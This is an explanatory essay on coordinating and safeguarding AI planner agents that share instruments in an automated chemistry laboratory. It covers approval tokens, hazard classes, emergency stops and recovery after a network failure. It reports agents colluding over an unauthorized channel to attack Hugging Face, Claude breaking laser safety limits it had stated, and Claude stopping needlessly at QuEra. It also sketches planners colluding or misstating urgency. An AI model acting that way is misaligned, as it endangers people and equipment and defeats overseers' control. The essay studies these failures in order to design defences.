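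Turner recommends screening proposed experiments before they run, controlling access, and recording who authorized the work. Tests should cover the complete system, including whether the screening recognizes prohibited experiments when an AI agent can act as well as write text. These measures would help each provider, but Turner does not discuss requests spread across several providers.

Screening across providers would require a way to link related requests. Providers could verify their customers' identities to a common standard, so that one customer cannot easily appear as several. They could also send requests to a shared screening body, or compare encrypted records in a way that reveals matches without disclosing the rest. A central hub such as SCP's would already have much of this information, but direct connections would require a separate arrangement.

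Each option has drawbacks. Companies want to keep their research confidential, and a shared archive of sensitive requests would be a target for theft. Broad rules would flag a lot of legitimate biology, so trained people would have to review the matches. A customer could also go to a provider outside the scheme. So although screening across providers would catch more than separate checks do, each laboratory would still need to know its customers and ask what an unusual request is for.

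## Deciding what AI agents may settle by themselves

Screening customers keeps some dangerous work out of a laboratory, but the laboratory also has to decide beforehand which choices planners A and B make alone, which the coordinator makes, and which need a person. The planners propose dozens of actions a day, and the instruments would stand idle all night if a person had to approve each one. Without any approval, one misread result could ruin an irreplaceable sample or burst a hot vial.

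### What changes when the planner is a language model

A conventional optimization program proposes the same experiment every time it receives the same data and random seed, but Zhu and colleagues point out that a language model can produce slightly different settings from identically worded requests. If someone tells planner A to warm a vial gently, it might choose 45 °C on Monday and 60 °C on Tuesday. A successful test on Monday is therefore weaker evidence of how the planner will behave on Tuesday than it would be for a conventional program.

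In the Lab Agent Protocol (LAP), a free-text request can only produce a proposed command. The planner describes its goal, and the instrument's software returns an exact command, along with any values it had to assume. If the goal is too vague, as in "scan this sample", the software asks for the missing values. The planner must confirm the command, and ordinary software checks it before anything moves. Zhu and colleagues present the translation from free text to command as a way to make commands repeatable, and leave safety to the checks that follow.

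A planner can also break a limit that it can state correctly. In *I gave Claude a laser*, an informal test described on the forum LessWrong, Claude controlled a power supply and a cheap laser diode. It could state the safety limits, plan around them and explain why they mattered, but it then broke them because it didn't check its actions against them. Instructions with specific numbers worked much better than general ones. This was one amateur test, but it supports putting limits in the drivers, where they apply whether or not the planner takes them into account.

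Planners can also be wrong about what has already happened, so the coordinator should check their reports against drivers and sensors. Such errors are more likely in long campaigns if the planner relies on an old conversation. The agent Liu and colleagues built for their LC-MS rereads the saved records at the start of each turn, so it can continue after a restart.

Finally, each planner works for its own campaign. Planner B's instructions describe a search for a solvent and give it no reason to avoid delaying campaign A.

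### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, distinguish three kinds of failure between AI agents:

- **Miscoordination** happens when agents have compatible goals but their actions don't fit together. For example, each planner leaves the 16:00 LC-MS slot for the other, and nobody uses it.
- **Conflict** happens when agents' goals differ and they fail to cooperate. Planner B fills the LC-MS queue to protect its samples, so planner A starts booking a day ahead, and both end up with slots they don't need.
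- **Collusion** is cooperation that people don't want. The planners might agree to confirm each other's false claims of urgency, so that both get past the coordinator's limits.

Miscoordination in physical laboratories seems to have been only mild. Liu and colleagues' agent twice tried to use the LC-MS while another session held it, and two of AutoDNA's procedures needed the same heater. Software caught the problem each time. There appear to be no published cases of AI planners conflicting or colluding over laboratory instruments, but hardly any laboratory has let two independent planners compete for them, so the absence of cases is weak reassurance.

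Agents that act only on computers have colluded. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated an attack on the company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board. About 700 joined the attack. A laboratory that wants its planners to work separately would need to block such channels, because telling them to work alone may not be enough.

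### Experiments on sharing scarce resources

The dining philosophers problem is the standard test of simultaneous choice. Philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs two forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left at the same moment, nobody can get a second one, and they deadlock.

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 on this problem. It varied the group size, whether the agents chose in turn or all at once, and whether they could send messages. The models coordinated well when they took turns. When they chose simultaneously, more than 95% of runs ended in deadlock under some conditions. The agents reached the same strategy by reasoning, and it failed because they all followed it. Allowing messages did not solve the problem and sometimes made it worse.

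Newer models may do better, but greater intelligence alone doesn't remove the cause. If planners A and B use the same model and have the same information, they tend to make the same choice, even when that choice is to back off and try again. Something has to break the tie, such as a random delay or a coordinator that picks one of them.

Other experiments test restraint. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five agents share a resource for up to twelve months. In the fishing version, the lake starts with 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever remains after each month's catch doubles, up to a maximum of 100. Each agent can take 10 tonnes a month indefinitely, because the remaining 50 tonnes grow back to 100. If each takes 15, the remaining 25 tonnes grow back to only 50, which is less than the 75 needed to repeat the catch.

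Most of the models exhausted the resource, and even the best sustained it in fewer than 54% of runs. Agents did better when they could talk to each other, and when a prompt made them consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. The models date from 2024, so the percentages are out of date. A replication by Curvo and colleagues (2025) added DeepSeek-V3 and again found that large models sustained the resource better than small ones. In mixed groups, the stronger models influenced the weaker ones to behave more like them.

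Better reasoning doesn't always help AI agents cooperate. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had models choose how much to contribute to a shared fund and whether to pay to punish those who contributed little. Models trained to reason at length, such as OpenAI's o1, cooperated less than some conventional ones.

These experiments are text games, so no sample degrades while the agents talk. The strongest lesson for a laboratory comes from *DPBench*, because two planners that request the arm and the centrifuge at the same moment face nearly the same problem as the dining philosophers.

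### Coordinator, negotiation, auction or quota

Suppose the LC-MS has 20 overnight slots of 25 minutes each. Planner A has 16 stable samples, and planner B has two that decay quickly. The laboratory could divide the slots in several ways.

| Method | Efficiency | Fairness | Resistance to hoarding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central coordinator | High if its information is accurate | Depends on the rules that people give it | Good, because it can take back unused slots |
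| Negotiation between planners | Can find useful swaps, but takes time and may fail | Favours a planner that argues well or exaggerates | Poor, because no planner has to give anything up |
| Auction | High for single slots, lower for linked ones | Depends on how people share out the credits | Moderate, because a planner can save up and buy a whole night |
| Fixed quotas | Low when demand is uneven | Equal shares, whatever the need | Good, because no planner can exceed its share |

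With fixed quotas of ten slots each, planner A runs ten samples and planner B runs two. Eight slots, or 3 hours and 20 minutes, go unused while planner A's other six samples wait. A simple improvement is to lend unused slots to the other planner until their owner asks for them. All 18 samples then run in one night, and planner B never waits longer than the run in progress.

In an auction, planners would bid with credits that the laboratory gives them each week. In a common design, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If a slot is worth 30 credits to planner A and 12 to planner B, planner A wins and pays 12. Planner A gains nothing by bidding less than 30, since its own bid doesn't set the price. But the planners could collude by agreeing that B will bid zero, and A would then pay nothing. Campaign B also needs linked slots. If planner B wins the reactor block but loses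 the LC-MS slot that follows, it has paid for a sample that will decay in the queue. Letting planners bid on combinations of slots solves this, but ten slots allow 1,023 combinations.

Negotiation uses information that only the planners have about how much each slot matters to their campaigns. Planner A might offer to trade its 22:00 slot for one at 02:00. But the planners may end up with different versions of the agreement, or planner B may overstate how fast its samples decay. The planners should therefore only propose a swap, and the coordinator should check it against tested time limits before changing the reservations.

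LAP lets a coordinator interrupt a job for a more urgent one, in which case the first job is cancelled. Cancelling works if the run is still in the queue but could be dangerous if a vial is already hot.

The size of a quota can also change how a planner works. Liu and colleagues replayed data from a 28-well plate and allowed their agent different numbers of LC-MS injections. With tight limits, it typically measured the best well at about the seventh injection. With 28 injections allowed, it worked through the plate in order and reached the best well at the 21st. They tried the largest allowance only once, so the evidence is weak, but a planner with plenty of instrument time may use it less carefully.

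A coordinator that lends unused quotas and lets planners propose swaps makes sense for the invented laboratory. An auction would add complexity and a new way to collude, with little benefit when there are only two campaigns.

### Permitted operations and hazard classes

A planner that has an LC-MS slot is still limited in what it may do with it. Bounded authority means people list the operations a planner may carry out and set limits on them before the campaign starts. Planner A might be allowed to heat its own vials up to 60 °C, make up to 40 LC-MS injections and use up to 3 litres of solvent. Anything else needs a person's approval.

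Whether an agent may decide by itself can also depend on the individual operation. *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to a trapped-ion experiment, where unchecked code could damage the apparatus. LAP applies it using four hazard classes.

| Class | What LAP includes | Example in the invented laboratory | Approval needed |
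|---|---|---|---|
| S0 | Emergency stops and aborts | Stop the arm | None |
| S1 | Routine, reversible and harmless operations | Measure a plentiful sample | None |
| S2 | Operations that are costly, hard to reverse or use up an irreplaceable sample | Inject the last of a product | A person's approval, or a standing permission |
| S3 | Hazardous operations, such as those with high pressure, lasers or robots near people | Heat a sealed vial above its solvent's boiling point | A designated safety authority's approval, and confirmation that the interlocks are satisfied |

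LAP gives each of an instrument's functions one class, even though heating an open vial to 40 °C is very different from heating a sealed one to 95 °C. The laboratory could define these as two functions with different limits. Robots near people are in S3, so a literal reading would require approval for each of the mobile robot's trips. At its usual six trips an hour, that would be 144 approvals a day, more than anyone would read. A more workable rule would be to restrict the robot's speed and route, test its scanner and brakes, and reserve S3 for movements outside those limits.

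A laboratory could also put a dangerous function in too low a class, by mistake or to avoid the paperwork. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the community set a minimum class for each kind of operation, but nobody has done so yet.

### An approval that fails when the temperature changes

For S3, and for S2 when there is no standing permission, LAP requires an approval token, a signed, single-use record that a person has approved one exact action. Suppose planner A wants to heat a sealed vial whose solvent boils at 65 °C:

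1. At 15:00 planner A asks to heat vial A-31 in position 3 at 80 °C for two hours. The block's software puts the request on hold.
2. The laboratory's safety officer receives the values and the hazard in ordinary words. She checks that the vial can withstand the pressure and approves the request at 15:05.
3. Her token names the task, the block, the operation and herself. It also has a one-time number, an expiry time of 15:35 and a fingerprint of the approved values.
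4. At 15:10 planner A receives a new LC-MS trace, changes the temperature to 95 °C and submits the request with the same token.
5. The block's software calculates the fingerprint of the new request. It doesn't match the one in the token, so the software refuses and the heater stays off.

The fingerprint is a SHA-256 hash, a number calculated from the complete request that changes unpredictably if even one digit of the request changes. LAP first converts the units and puts the values in a fixed order, so a request for 353.15 K, which equals 80 °C, would pass. A request for 75 °C would fail, although it is probably safer. The values should also include the vial's code, because otherwise planner A could use the approval for a different mixture.

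Making the token single-use matters when a step fails partway, as with the jammed syringe pump. The planner can't reuse the token to repeat the addition, so somebody has to look at the vial and approve the next step.

An action with a valid token can still be unsafe. The officer may have approved it without reading it, and a faulty instrument could run without checking the token. Conditions can also change between 15:05 and 15:35. Another campaign might have taken the extraction capacity that the vial would need if it leaked, so the coordinator must still check the shared budgets just before heating starts. Zhu and colleagues plan to test that changing any approved value invalidates the token, but have not yet done so.

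### One approval for a whole campaign

Liu and colleagues tested a broader kind of permission on real equipment and reported the results in November 2026. Their agent had to find which of six oxidizing systems, each at four strengths, produced the most 4,4'-dimethylazobenzene, an orange dye component. People prepared the plate by hand. The agent drafted the campaign's limits, which covered the goal, the measurement method, the wells it could use, and the volume and number of injections. A researcher approved these limits once and separately switched on the agent's permission to act.

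From then on the agent chose the order of measurements and which ones to repeat. At one point it worked for 8 hours and 27 minutes without a message from the researcher, submitting 13 wells and analysing 16 results. It flagged two sample transfers that had probably failed, and three organic chemists agreed with its identification of the product. The agent couldn't approve its own campaign, add wells, exceed the injection limit or alter the log of its actions. When it tried to start an injection before the researcher had switched on its permission, the software blocked it, and the agent posted a request for her to review.

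About 20 minutes after approval, the researcher, rather than the agent, asked for every well to be measured and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change went straight into the campaign record without a new approval. The campaign used exactly 20 injections, so nothing went wrong. But in a shared laboratory, such a change could take time that the coordinator had reserved for another campaign. An amendment should go through the same approval as the original limits, and the coordinator should recheck its reservations.

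The trial is good evidence that one approval can cover a long series of routine measurements. It is much weaker evidence about hazardous work, because an LC-MS injection would normally be in S1. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their checks control which actions reach the instrument but do not assess whether an experiment is chemically dangerous. They propose adding a separate chemical-safety agent before a person approves the limits.

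### Too many questions at QuEra, too few at Genentech

Two trials of the Model Hardware Standard, Anthropic's specification for connecting agents to instruments, show how hard it is for a model to judge when to ask. QuEra builds quantum computers whose lasers must stay at extremely precise frequencies. A vibration or a blocked beam can knock a laser off its frequency, and it may then settle at a wrong one that looks stable. An expert needs 5 to 10 minutes to return it to the correct frequency. QuEra asked Claude to write a program that could do this without an expert.

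noze, summarizing the case studies that Anthropic's partners wrote, explains that QuEra divided the work between four instances of Claude. One proposed a change, one wrote it into the program, one ran the program on the laser, and one read the log. They repeated this hundreds of times overnight. But Claude often stopped for confirmation before actions that it considered even slightly risky, and some experiments waited all night for an answer. QuEra's team accepted this, commenting that "an overly cautious agent is preferable to one that is not cautious enough". noze gives no figure for the hours lost, and QuEra's *Holding the Light* (2026), the company's own article, leaves the waits out.

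At Genentech, Claude ran a protein measurement with a liquid handler, a robot arm and a plate reader. It had to find good pipetting speeds, and chose about 140 µl per second for water and 10 µl per second for a thicker protein solution. The company's automation experts considered these speeds reasonable. Claude also recovered by itself when the machine failed to pick up pipette tips.

The foaming mentioned earlier, however, got worse when Claude retried. Bubbles change the volume the pipette draws up, confuse the sensors that detect the liquid's surface, and distort the final optical reading. According to noze, after experts explained the cause, Claude switched to a clean well and mixed less, and it kept to this approach for the rest of the run. Anthropic itself says that Claude's physical reasoning still needs expert oversight.

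Claude stopped too readily in one trial and too late in the other. The tasks were too different for a direct comparison, but both suggest that a planner shouldn't rely on its own judgment of risk to decide when to ask for help. A fixed rule would have limited the damage at Genentech. In their replays, Liu and colleagues told the agent to treat an injection as invalid if a reference signal fell below a set number, repeat it once, and report the well as unmeasurable if the repeat also failed. A similar rule for bubbles could let the agent retry once, in a clean well, before calling a person.

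Two other trials that noze describes show where a planner could reasonably act alone and where it should ask. At Carnegie Mellon University, an agent found that its highest concentration had overloaded the measurement. It discarded the plate, halved that concentration and repeated the experiment without asking anyone. That is fine if plates are cheap and the samples are replaceable. At Tetsuwan Scientific, a camera detected bubbles in a tube held by a robot arm. The system looked for other devices that might help and proposed in a Slack message to spin the tube gently in a centrifuge. In the invented laboratory, such a proposal should also go to the coordinator, because planner B's vials might be in the rotor.

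### Approval fatigue and idle instruments

If planners A and B send 60 requests a day and each takes two minutes to assess, a reviewer spends two hours a day on approvals. After a week of harmless requests, the reviewer may start approving them unread, including a dangerous one. Zhu and colleagues recommend making S3 operations rare, limiting how fast requests can arrive, and requiring two people for some approvals. For frequent S2 operations, they prefer standing permissions with a defined scope.

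Waiting has a cost too, and even a small tendency to ask adds up overnight. Suppose a planner takes 40 steps in a night and has a 5% chance of stopping for approval at each. The chance that it gets through the night without stopping is:

0.95^40 ≈ 13%

So it would stop on about 87% of nights. If the chance at each step were 1%, it would stop on about a third of them.

For damage that only costs money, a laboratory can compare the two costs. Asking is worthwhile when:

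probability of damage × cost of damage > cost of waiting

If an idle night costs $500 and a broken instrument $20,000, a planner should wait for approval whenever the chance of breaking the instrument is above 2.5%. This rule is for people setting the hazard classes. The planner shouldn't apply it by itself, because it is likely to get the probability wrong, as Claude did with the bubbles. The rule also doesn't apply to injuries, which nobody should offset against instrument time.

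Seeking approvals earlier can avoid much of the choice. Before the staff leave, the coordinator can ask each planner for the S2 and S3 steps it expects to need overnight, and a person can review them together. These approvals need a longer expiry time, and the coordinator still has to check the laboratory's current state when each step begins. If an unexpected question comes up at 02:00, the planner should move its sample to a hold point and release the instruments so the other campaign can use them. Keeping the reactor block reserved while the planner waits for an answer would delay both campaigns.

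### Fixed scripts that run without the agent

Much of this questioning disappears if the agent writes a program that later runs without it. QuEra uses the result of its trial this way. The finished program reads the instruments, identifies the kind of disturbance and selects a recovery. It reports success only when the laser is stable and a separate measurement confirms the right frequency. People can read every branch, and the same readings always lead to the same choice.

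QuEra tested the program with seven kinds of disturbance, 100 times each, and it succeeded in 695 of 700 trials. The easier recoveries took 0.9 to 5.4 seconds and the hardest took 10 to 14. The test equipment caused all five failures in the same way, and the program did not report success in any of them. During the weeks of the pilot, the laser jumped to a wrong frequency 43 times on its own, and the program corrected it every time.

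An earlier program that QuEra's staff wrote by hand worked 58% of the time, according to noze. QuEra says a team spent two to three weeks on it, while noze says several months, so it is hard to tell how much labour Claude saved. Reliability improved greatly by either account, though QuEra ran the tests itself, on a testbed rather than on its production machines.

For safety, the most important result is that the program never reported a wrong frequency as correct in 700 trials. If an error occurs in none of *n* independent trials, its true rate is probably below 3 ÷ *n*, with 95% confidence, which here is about 0.4%. This limit applies only to disturbances like those in the test. QuEra criticizes its earlier program for handling only the failures its authors had thought of, and the new program has the same limitation, although it covers many more failures.

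Writing the program also moves some of the risk to the development stage, because Claude experimented on a live laser for hundreds of rounds before there was a finished program to inspect. QuEra ran these experiments on dedicated equipment with enforced limits, and a laser specialist more than once stopped Claude from pursuing results that looked right but were wrong. The invented laboratory would need the same separation, so planner A should not develop a new centrifuge routine while campaign B's vials are in the rotor.

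A script that works well for one campaign can still fail in a shared laboratory. Leaving the block at 80 °C may have been safe when planner A had it to itself, but not when campaign B will use it next with a solvent. The script should request locks and budgets from the coordinator each time it runs, and stop at a hold point if it reaches a state it wasn't tested in. Approval should cover one exact version of the script. LAP's fingerprint idea could enforce this, since the approval would no longer match if planner A changed a single line.

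Scripts suit repetitive work, such as loading the centrifuge, preparing the LC-MS or recovering a laser. They are less suited to choosing the next catalyst, where the aim is to respond to unexpected results. For now, QuEra keeps the same distinction. Its recovery program runs without Claude, while finer tuning of the laser still involves Claude. In the invented laboratory, planner A could choose the catalyst and temperature within its approved limits, and scripts that people have inspected and tested could operate everything that moves, heats or spins.

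## Stopping and restarting a shared laboratory

Anything that moves, heats or spins also needs a way to stop, and cutting the power is often the wrong way to do it. Suppose planner A's syringe pump is adding a reagent to a vial, the reaction gives off heat, and the reactor block is cooling the vial. A master switch would stop the pump, but it would also stop the cooling and stirring while the reagent already in the vial kept reacting. If the block were hot instead, the same switch could stop the arm directly above it with an open vial of solvent in the gripper. The extraction system would also stop, so it would no longer remove the solvent vapour.

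### A safe state for each device

The laboratory has to decide in advance what each device does when a stop command arrives. A device's safe state is the condition in which staff may leave it unattended, and it is not always "off".

| Device | Safe state | What cutting the power could do |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor block | Heater off, stirrer on, and cooling on for any reaction that gives off heat | Let a reaction overheat |
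| Centrifuge | Rotor at rest, lid latched | Leave the rotor coasting without a brake, behind a latch that may need power to stay shut |
| LC-MS | Run finished, clean solvent in the column, vacuum pump on | Leave sample in the column and damage the instrument as the vacuum fails |
| Robot arm | Gripper empty, arm folded clear of other devices, brakes on | Open the gripper and drop a vial |
| Mobile robot | Parked away from exits and solvents, load secure, brakes on | Leave it blocking a door |

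The arm is the hardest case because it may have to move to become safe. In *Accelerating Laboratory Automation Through Robot Skill Learning For Sample Scraping* (2022), a robot that scrapes powder out of vials returns to its start position if it presses too hard, which reduces the risk of breaking the glass. When the scraper jammed in a vial, the robot could not pull free and a person had to reset it.

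A robot arm can respond to a fault in several ways, depending on what still works. *Head-to-Head autonomous racing at the limits of handling in the A2RL challenge* (2026) describes a driverless car that can slow to a stop while still planning its path, follow the last safe emergency path, or apply all its brakes and steer straight. The laboratory's arm could similarly plan a route to a free rack position, follow a stored route to one, or stop where it is with the gripper closed.

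Machine-safety standards also divide stops into categories. A category 0 stop cuts the power at once, category 1 brings the machine to rest and then cuts the power, and category 2 leaves the power on. Category 1 usually suits an arm that is carrying a vial. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, notes that a stop belongs to a category only if its power and motion follow the sequence that category requires. A driver that sends "stop" but leaves the motors powered has not performed a category 1 stop.

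### Four levels of stop

Few faults justify stopping the whole laboratory. If one planner's results look wrong, pausing its campaign is enough, but a broken vial on the floor affects every robot that might drive through it.

| Level | Who may trigger it | What the coordinator tells the other agents |
|---|---|---|
| Pause one campaign | Its planner, the coordinator or any member of staff | Which reservations are free, and which positions still hold samples |
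| Isolate one device | Any agent using it, the coordinator, its own interlock or any member of staff | That the device is unavailable, what is inside, and whether it is still hot or moving |
| Stop a zone | Anyone in the room, a safety sensor or the coordinator | The zone's boundary, the closed routes, and where the stopped robots are |
| Stop the laboratory | Anyone in the room, a fire or gas alarm, or the coordinator | That all new work must wait, why, and who may authorize a restart |

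Pausing is the gentlest level but can be the slowest. Campaign B has no hold point during its 40-minute reaction, so a pause that begins just after heating starts cannot take full effect for 40 minutes. If the danger requires faster action, the coordinator has to isolate the block and accept losing the samples.

A planner should be able to pause its own campaign and isolate a device it is using, but not stop a zone by itself, because it has little information about what else is happening there. It can raise an alarm and let the coordinator or a person decide whether to stop the zone.

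### Emergency stops that ignore leases

A lock must never prevent someone from stopping a dangerous machine. Under LAP, an emergency stop bypasses the queue, the lease and any restrictions on the sender's access. An instrument must accept the stop from any authenticated party whose lease or access credential for that instrument is valid, or was valid at any point since the latest lease began. A human safety authority may also send an emergency stop. The running task then ends as "failed", with a flag showing that an emergency stop was the cause.

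This is the right priority, but the rule leaves gaps. If planner B detects smoke from a block that only planner A may use, planner B is not authorized to stop it and must alert the coordinator or a person. LAP also leaves the physical response to each instrument's software, so an "immediate halt" could switch off cooling that a reaction needs. LAP's commands include a stop but no reset.

LAP allows a task to resume automatically after an interlock trips and then clears, which is risky in a shared laboratory. If a chemist opens the guard around the arm, moves a vial and closes the guard, the arm could resume at once and lower another vial onto the one she moved. Machinery rules usually require somebody to start the machine separately after a guard is closed or a stop button is released.

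False stops become a bigger problem as the number of agents grows. If each planner wrongly stops a device once in 250 hours of operation, two planners cause a false stop about every five days, and twenty cause one every 12.5 hours. Each false stop could ruin eight vials. A malicious agent, or a person with stolen credentials, could also stop the block every time it restarted. Zhu and colleagues' threat model includes agents that hoard reservations, but not agents that abuse the emergency stop.

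Requiring approval for each stop would be worse, because the approval might come too late. It is better to make false stops traceable and limit the harm they do. If a stop puts the device into its safe state, many samples will survive. The log should identify who sent each stop, and the coordinator can withdraw an agent's access after repeated false stops. The physical buttons must keep working for everyone.

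### What must work without the network

An emergency command that travels over the network is useless when the network is down. Each device therefore needs protection that works without the AI planner, the coordinator or the network:

- hard-wired interlocks, such as a thermostat that cuts power to the heater;
- local time limits, such as a maximum running time for the pump;
- a set response to loss of contact, stored in the device or in a small controller beside it.

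Some processes happen too fast for any remote command to stop them in time. *Safe-SDL* gives the example of flash Joule heating, which heats a material above 3,000 K within milliseconds. It also describes relief valves and rupture disks, which release excess pressure even if the whole control system has failed.

The most dependable protection is an experiment that cannot get too hot. *Safe-SDL* recommends designs in which even a complete loss of cooling stays within the materials' limits. In the earlier pump example, the full reaction releases 1,200 J, enough to take the vial to 85 °C. If the mixture is stable only up to 70 °C, the most heat it may release is:

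(70 °C − 25 °C) × 20 J per °C = 900 J

Planner A would have to use three-quarters of the reagent. The vial would then stay within its limit even if the cooling failed and all the reagent reacted at once.

### The independence that IEC 61508 and 61511 require

The International Electrotechnical Commission's IEC 61508 is a general standard for safety systems that use electronics or software, and its IEC 61511 applies that standard to process industries such as chemicals and oil refining. The first edition of IEC 61511, reproduced in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety* (2003), covers systems that "place and/or maintain the process in a safe state". Like *Safe-SDL*, it gives priority to inherently safe designs, with protective systems for the remaining risk.

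IEC 61511 normally calls for a protective system separate from the ordinary controls. According to The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate?* (2017), the separation covers the sensors, the logic, the wiring and the final elements (the parts that act on the process). For the reactor block, full separation would mean a second temperature probe wired to its own relay, which opens its own switch in the heater's power supply.

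A separate cut-out can lose its benefit if it shares the controller's probe. Suppose that probe sticks at a low reading once in ten years, so the heater stays on. If the cut-out has its own probe and fails one time in 50, the block would overheat about once in 500 years. If it uses the controller's probe, the block would overheat once in ten years, however reliable the relay is. Edition 2.1 of the IEC standard includes specific requirements for preventing such common-cause failures. A backup copy of the coordinator isn't independent protection either, because a software fault could disable both copies.

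The standards grade protective systems by safety integrity level. At level 1, the lowest, a system that acts only occasionally may fail between 1% and 10% of the times it is needed. Each higher level is ten times stricter. The cut-out in the example would meet level 1 for reliability, but the standards also set requirements for its design, testing and maintenance.

Some systems in use do not fully separate the controls from the protection. The 61508 Association describes systems in which the two share a network, an engineer's workstation or even a processor. Sharing makes independence harder to demonstrate and increases the cybersecurity risk. The association also warns about having the same team develop and modify both parts. A laboratory should apply that warning to AI as well, so a planner that can rewrite the heater's driver should have no access to the cut-out's settings.

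IEC 61511 was written for industrial plants, and a small research laboratory may not need to follow it in full. But a second probe and a relay are simple to fit, and they work even if every program in the laboratory is wrong.

### A network failure at 02:00

Devices need to detect when they have lost contact with the coordinator. The coordinator can send each one a heartbeat, a short message at regular intervals to show that it is still working. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* proposes that a lost heartbeat should block further actions and trigger a preset safe response, and that each laboratory should assess the delays on its own hardware.

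Suppose the invented laboratory sends a heartbeat every 5 seconds, and a device acts on its own after 15 seconds without one. At 02:00 the pump is halfway through adding 4 ml of reagent over 30 minutes. The vial is at about 37 °C, in a block held at 25 °C. The arm is carrying an open vial, the centrifuge has six minutes left to spin, and the mobile robot is on its way to the LC-MS.

| Time | What happens | Remaining exposure |
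|---|---|---|
| 02:00:00 | The network fails just after a heartbeat. All the devices carry on. | The pump is adding reagent, and nobody can stop it remotely. |
| 02:00:15 | The pump stops, and the block keeps cooling and stirring. The arm heads for its reserved rack position. The mobile robot continues only to the end of its reserved route segment. | Some of the reagent in the vial has not reacted yet. |
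| 02:01 | The arm has put down its vial and folded. The mobile robot has parked. | The robot may be in someone's way, and its vial is waiting. |
| 02:06 | The centrifuge finishes, and its lid stays latched. | Campaign B's vials are waiting inside. |
| 02:10 | The vial in the block has cooled to about 28 °C. | Little danger from heat, but the sample is half-finished. |
| 02:25 | The network returns. The devices report their states but do not move. | Old commands could still arrive. |

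During the first 15 seconds, the pump adds 0.03 ml, which can warm the vial by at most 0.5 °C. With a five-minute timeout, it would add 0.67 ml, enough to warm the vial by 10 °C. The reagent already in the vial is a larger hazard. If 1 ml of it had not reacted, it could release another 300 J and heat the vial from 37 °C to 52 °C, so the block must keep cooling after the pump stops.

A shorter timeout would reduce the exposure but cause more false alarms. If the network randomly loses 1% of heartbeats, a device will miss three in a row about once every 58 days. It will miss two in a row nearly twice a day, so a 10-second timeout would keep interrupting experiments. Real losses tend to come in bursts, so the laboratory should measure them before choosing a timeout.

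A heartbeat is also misleading if a separate program keeps sending it after the coordinator's scheduler has frozen. The coordinator should therefore send a heartbeat only after its scheduler has completed another cycle. The racing car's software guards against a similar problem with a watchdog, which checks that each part is still updating its status. The coordinator also needs a way to call staff without the failed network, since an e-mail or Slack message would not get out.

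### Restarting in order

*Physical AI* distinguishes three stages of recovery: removing the immediate hazard, restoring the conditions for the task, and continuing the task. At 02:25 the laboratory has completed only the first. Rebooting the coordinator would restore its software, but campaign B's vials would still be in the centrifuge. The rest of the recovery has five steps:

1. Inspect the laboratory.
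2. Reconcile the coordinator's record with what is physically there.
3. Void old leases and queued commands.
4. Dispose of doubtful samples.
5. Resume one campaign at a time.

The old commands are still valid during the inspection, so the inspector should first isolate the arm and the mobile robot at their own switches. She then looks for spills, broken glass, hot surfaces and misplaced vials, and finds out why the network failed.

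An operator can sometimes do part of the recovery remotely. In *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions*, Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues (2026) had people steer a robot arm with a 3D mouse while watching through a camera on its wrist. The participants had to finish an interrupted vial transfer, replace a missing vial holder and pick up a dropped vial. They tended to finish sooner when separate keys controlled some of the tilting than when one knob controlled everything. The faults were staged and the study had few participants. The approach could keep people away from a hazardous spill, but it would not help while the network is down.

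**Reconciliation** means checking every position, because the record stopped being reliable at 02:00. *A Passive AI System for Verifying Physical State on Automated Liquid Handlers* (2026) describes a camera system that does this for a pipetting robot. The system compares 14 regions of the robot's deck with the expected layout and labels items as correct, missing, in the wrong slot or not part of the experiment. It runs independently of the robot's controller, so a fault in the controller won't necessarily affect the camera system. It identifies the equipment on the deck but not the liquid inside that equipment, so the person also has to read the pump's syringe to find out how much reagent went in.

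**Voiding** should wait until the coordinator has worked out which of the last commands the devices carried out. The coordinator then cancels every lease, deletes the queued commands, stops any old scripts and raises each device's grant number so that the driver refuses late messages. The planners receive the updated record and must submit new requests.

**Doubtful samples** include planner A's half-finished vial. Adding the remaining 2 ml now would not reproduce the planned experiment, so somebody should make sure the reaction has finished and then discard the mixture in a compatible waste bottle. Campaign B's vials may still be usable if they are within their tested waiting time, but the coordinator should flag them as delayed either way.

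The planners also need to treat a discarded sample as missing data, not a bad result. *La Agente Óptima* describes a recovery from this mistake. An AI agent was searching for a mixture whose droplets met a surface at an angle of 65°, and its program recorded every failed measurement as 180°. One measurement failed because the mixture was impossible to prepare. Two others failed on promising mixtures because a lamp had shifted and the camera software could not find the droplet's edge. The false values steered the search away from promising mixtures.

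After reviewing the results, the agent proposed starting a new campaign with the 18 valid measurements and leaving out the false ones. The new program would retry a failed measurement up to twice before recording it as missing. An operator approved the change, and the next five experiments ran without a failure. The agent corrected the data, but a person had to find the shifted lamp. Published accounts of a shared laboratory restarting after a full stop are much harder to find.

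**Resuming one campaign at a time** makes a recurring fault easier to trace. The coordinator can first run a simple transfer with an empty vial, then restart the campaign with the most urgent samples, and add the other after the first completes a full cycle. If both campaigns restart together after a long stop, the block, the centrifuge and the mobile robot's charger may all draw peak power at once, which would overload their shared circuit and stop the laboratory again.

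## Testing the whole system before and during use

Restarting the campaigns one at a time can confirm that each works alone, but it doesn't test how they behave together. Suppose each campaign's next job has ten steps. Each job keeps its own order, but the steps of the two jobs can mix in any way. Choosing which 10 of the 20 places in the sequence go to campaign A settles the whole order, so the number of possible orders is:

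20! ÷ (10! × 10!) = 184,756

If two campaigns, A and B, each have ten steps that must run in sequence, their steps can be interleaved in 184,756 orders. Testing each campaign separately covers at most two of these, all of A followed by all of B, and the reverse. Testing every order would take about 21 years at an hour each. A third ten-step campaign would raise the number of orders to about 5.6 trillion.

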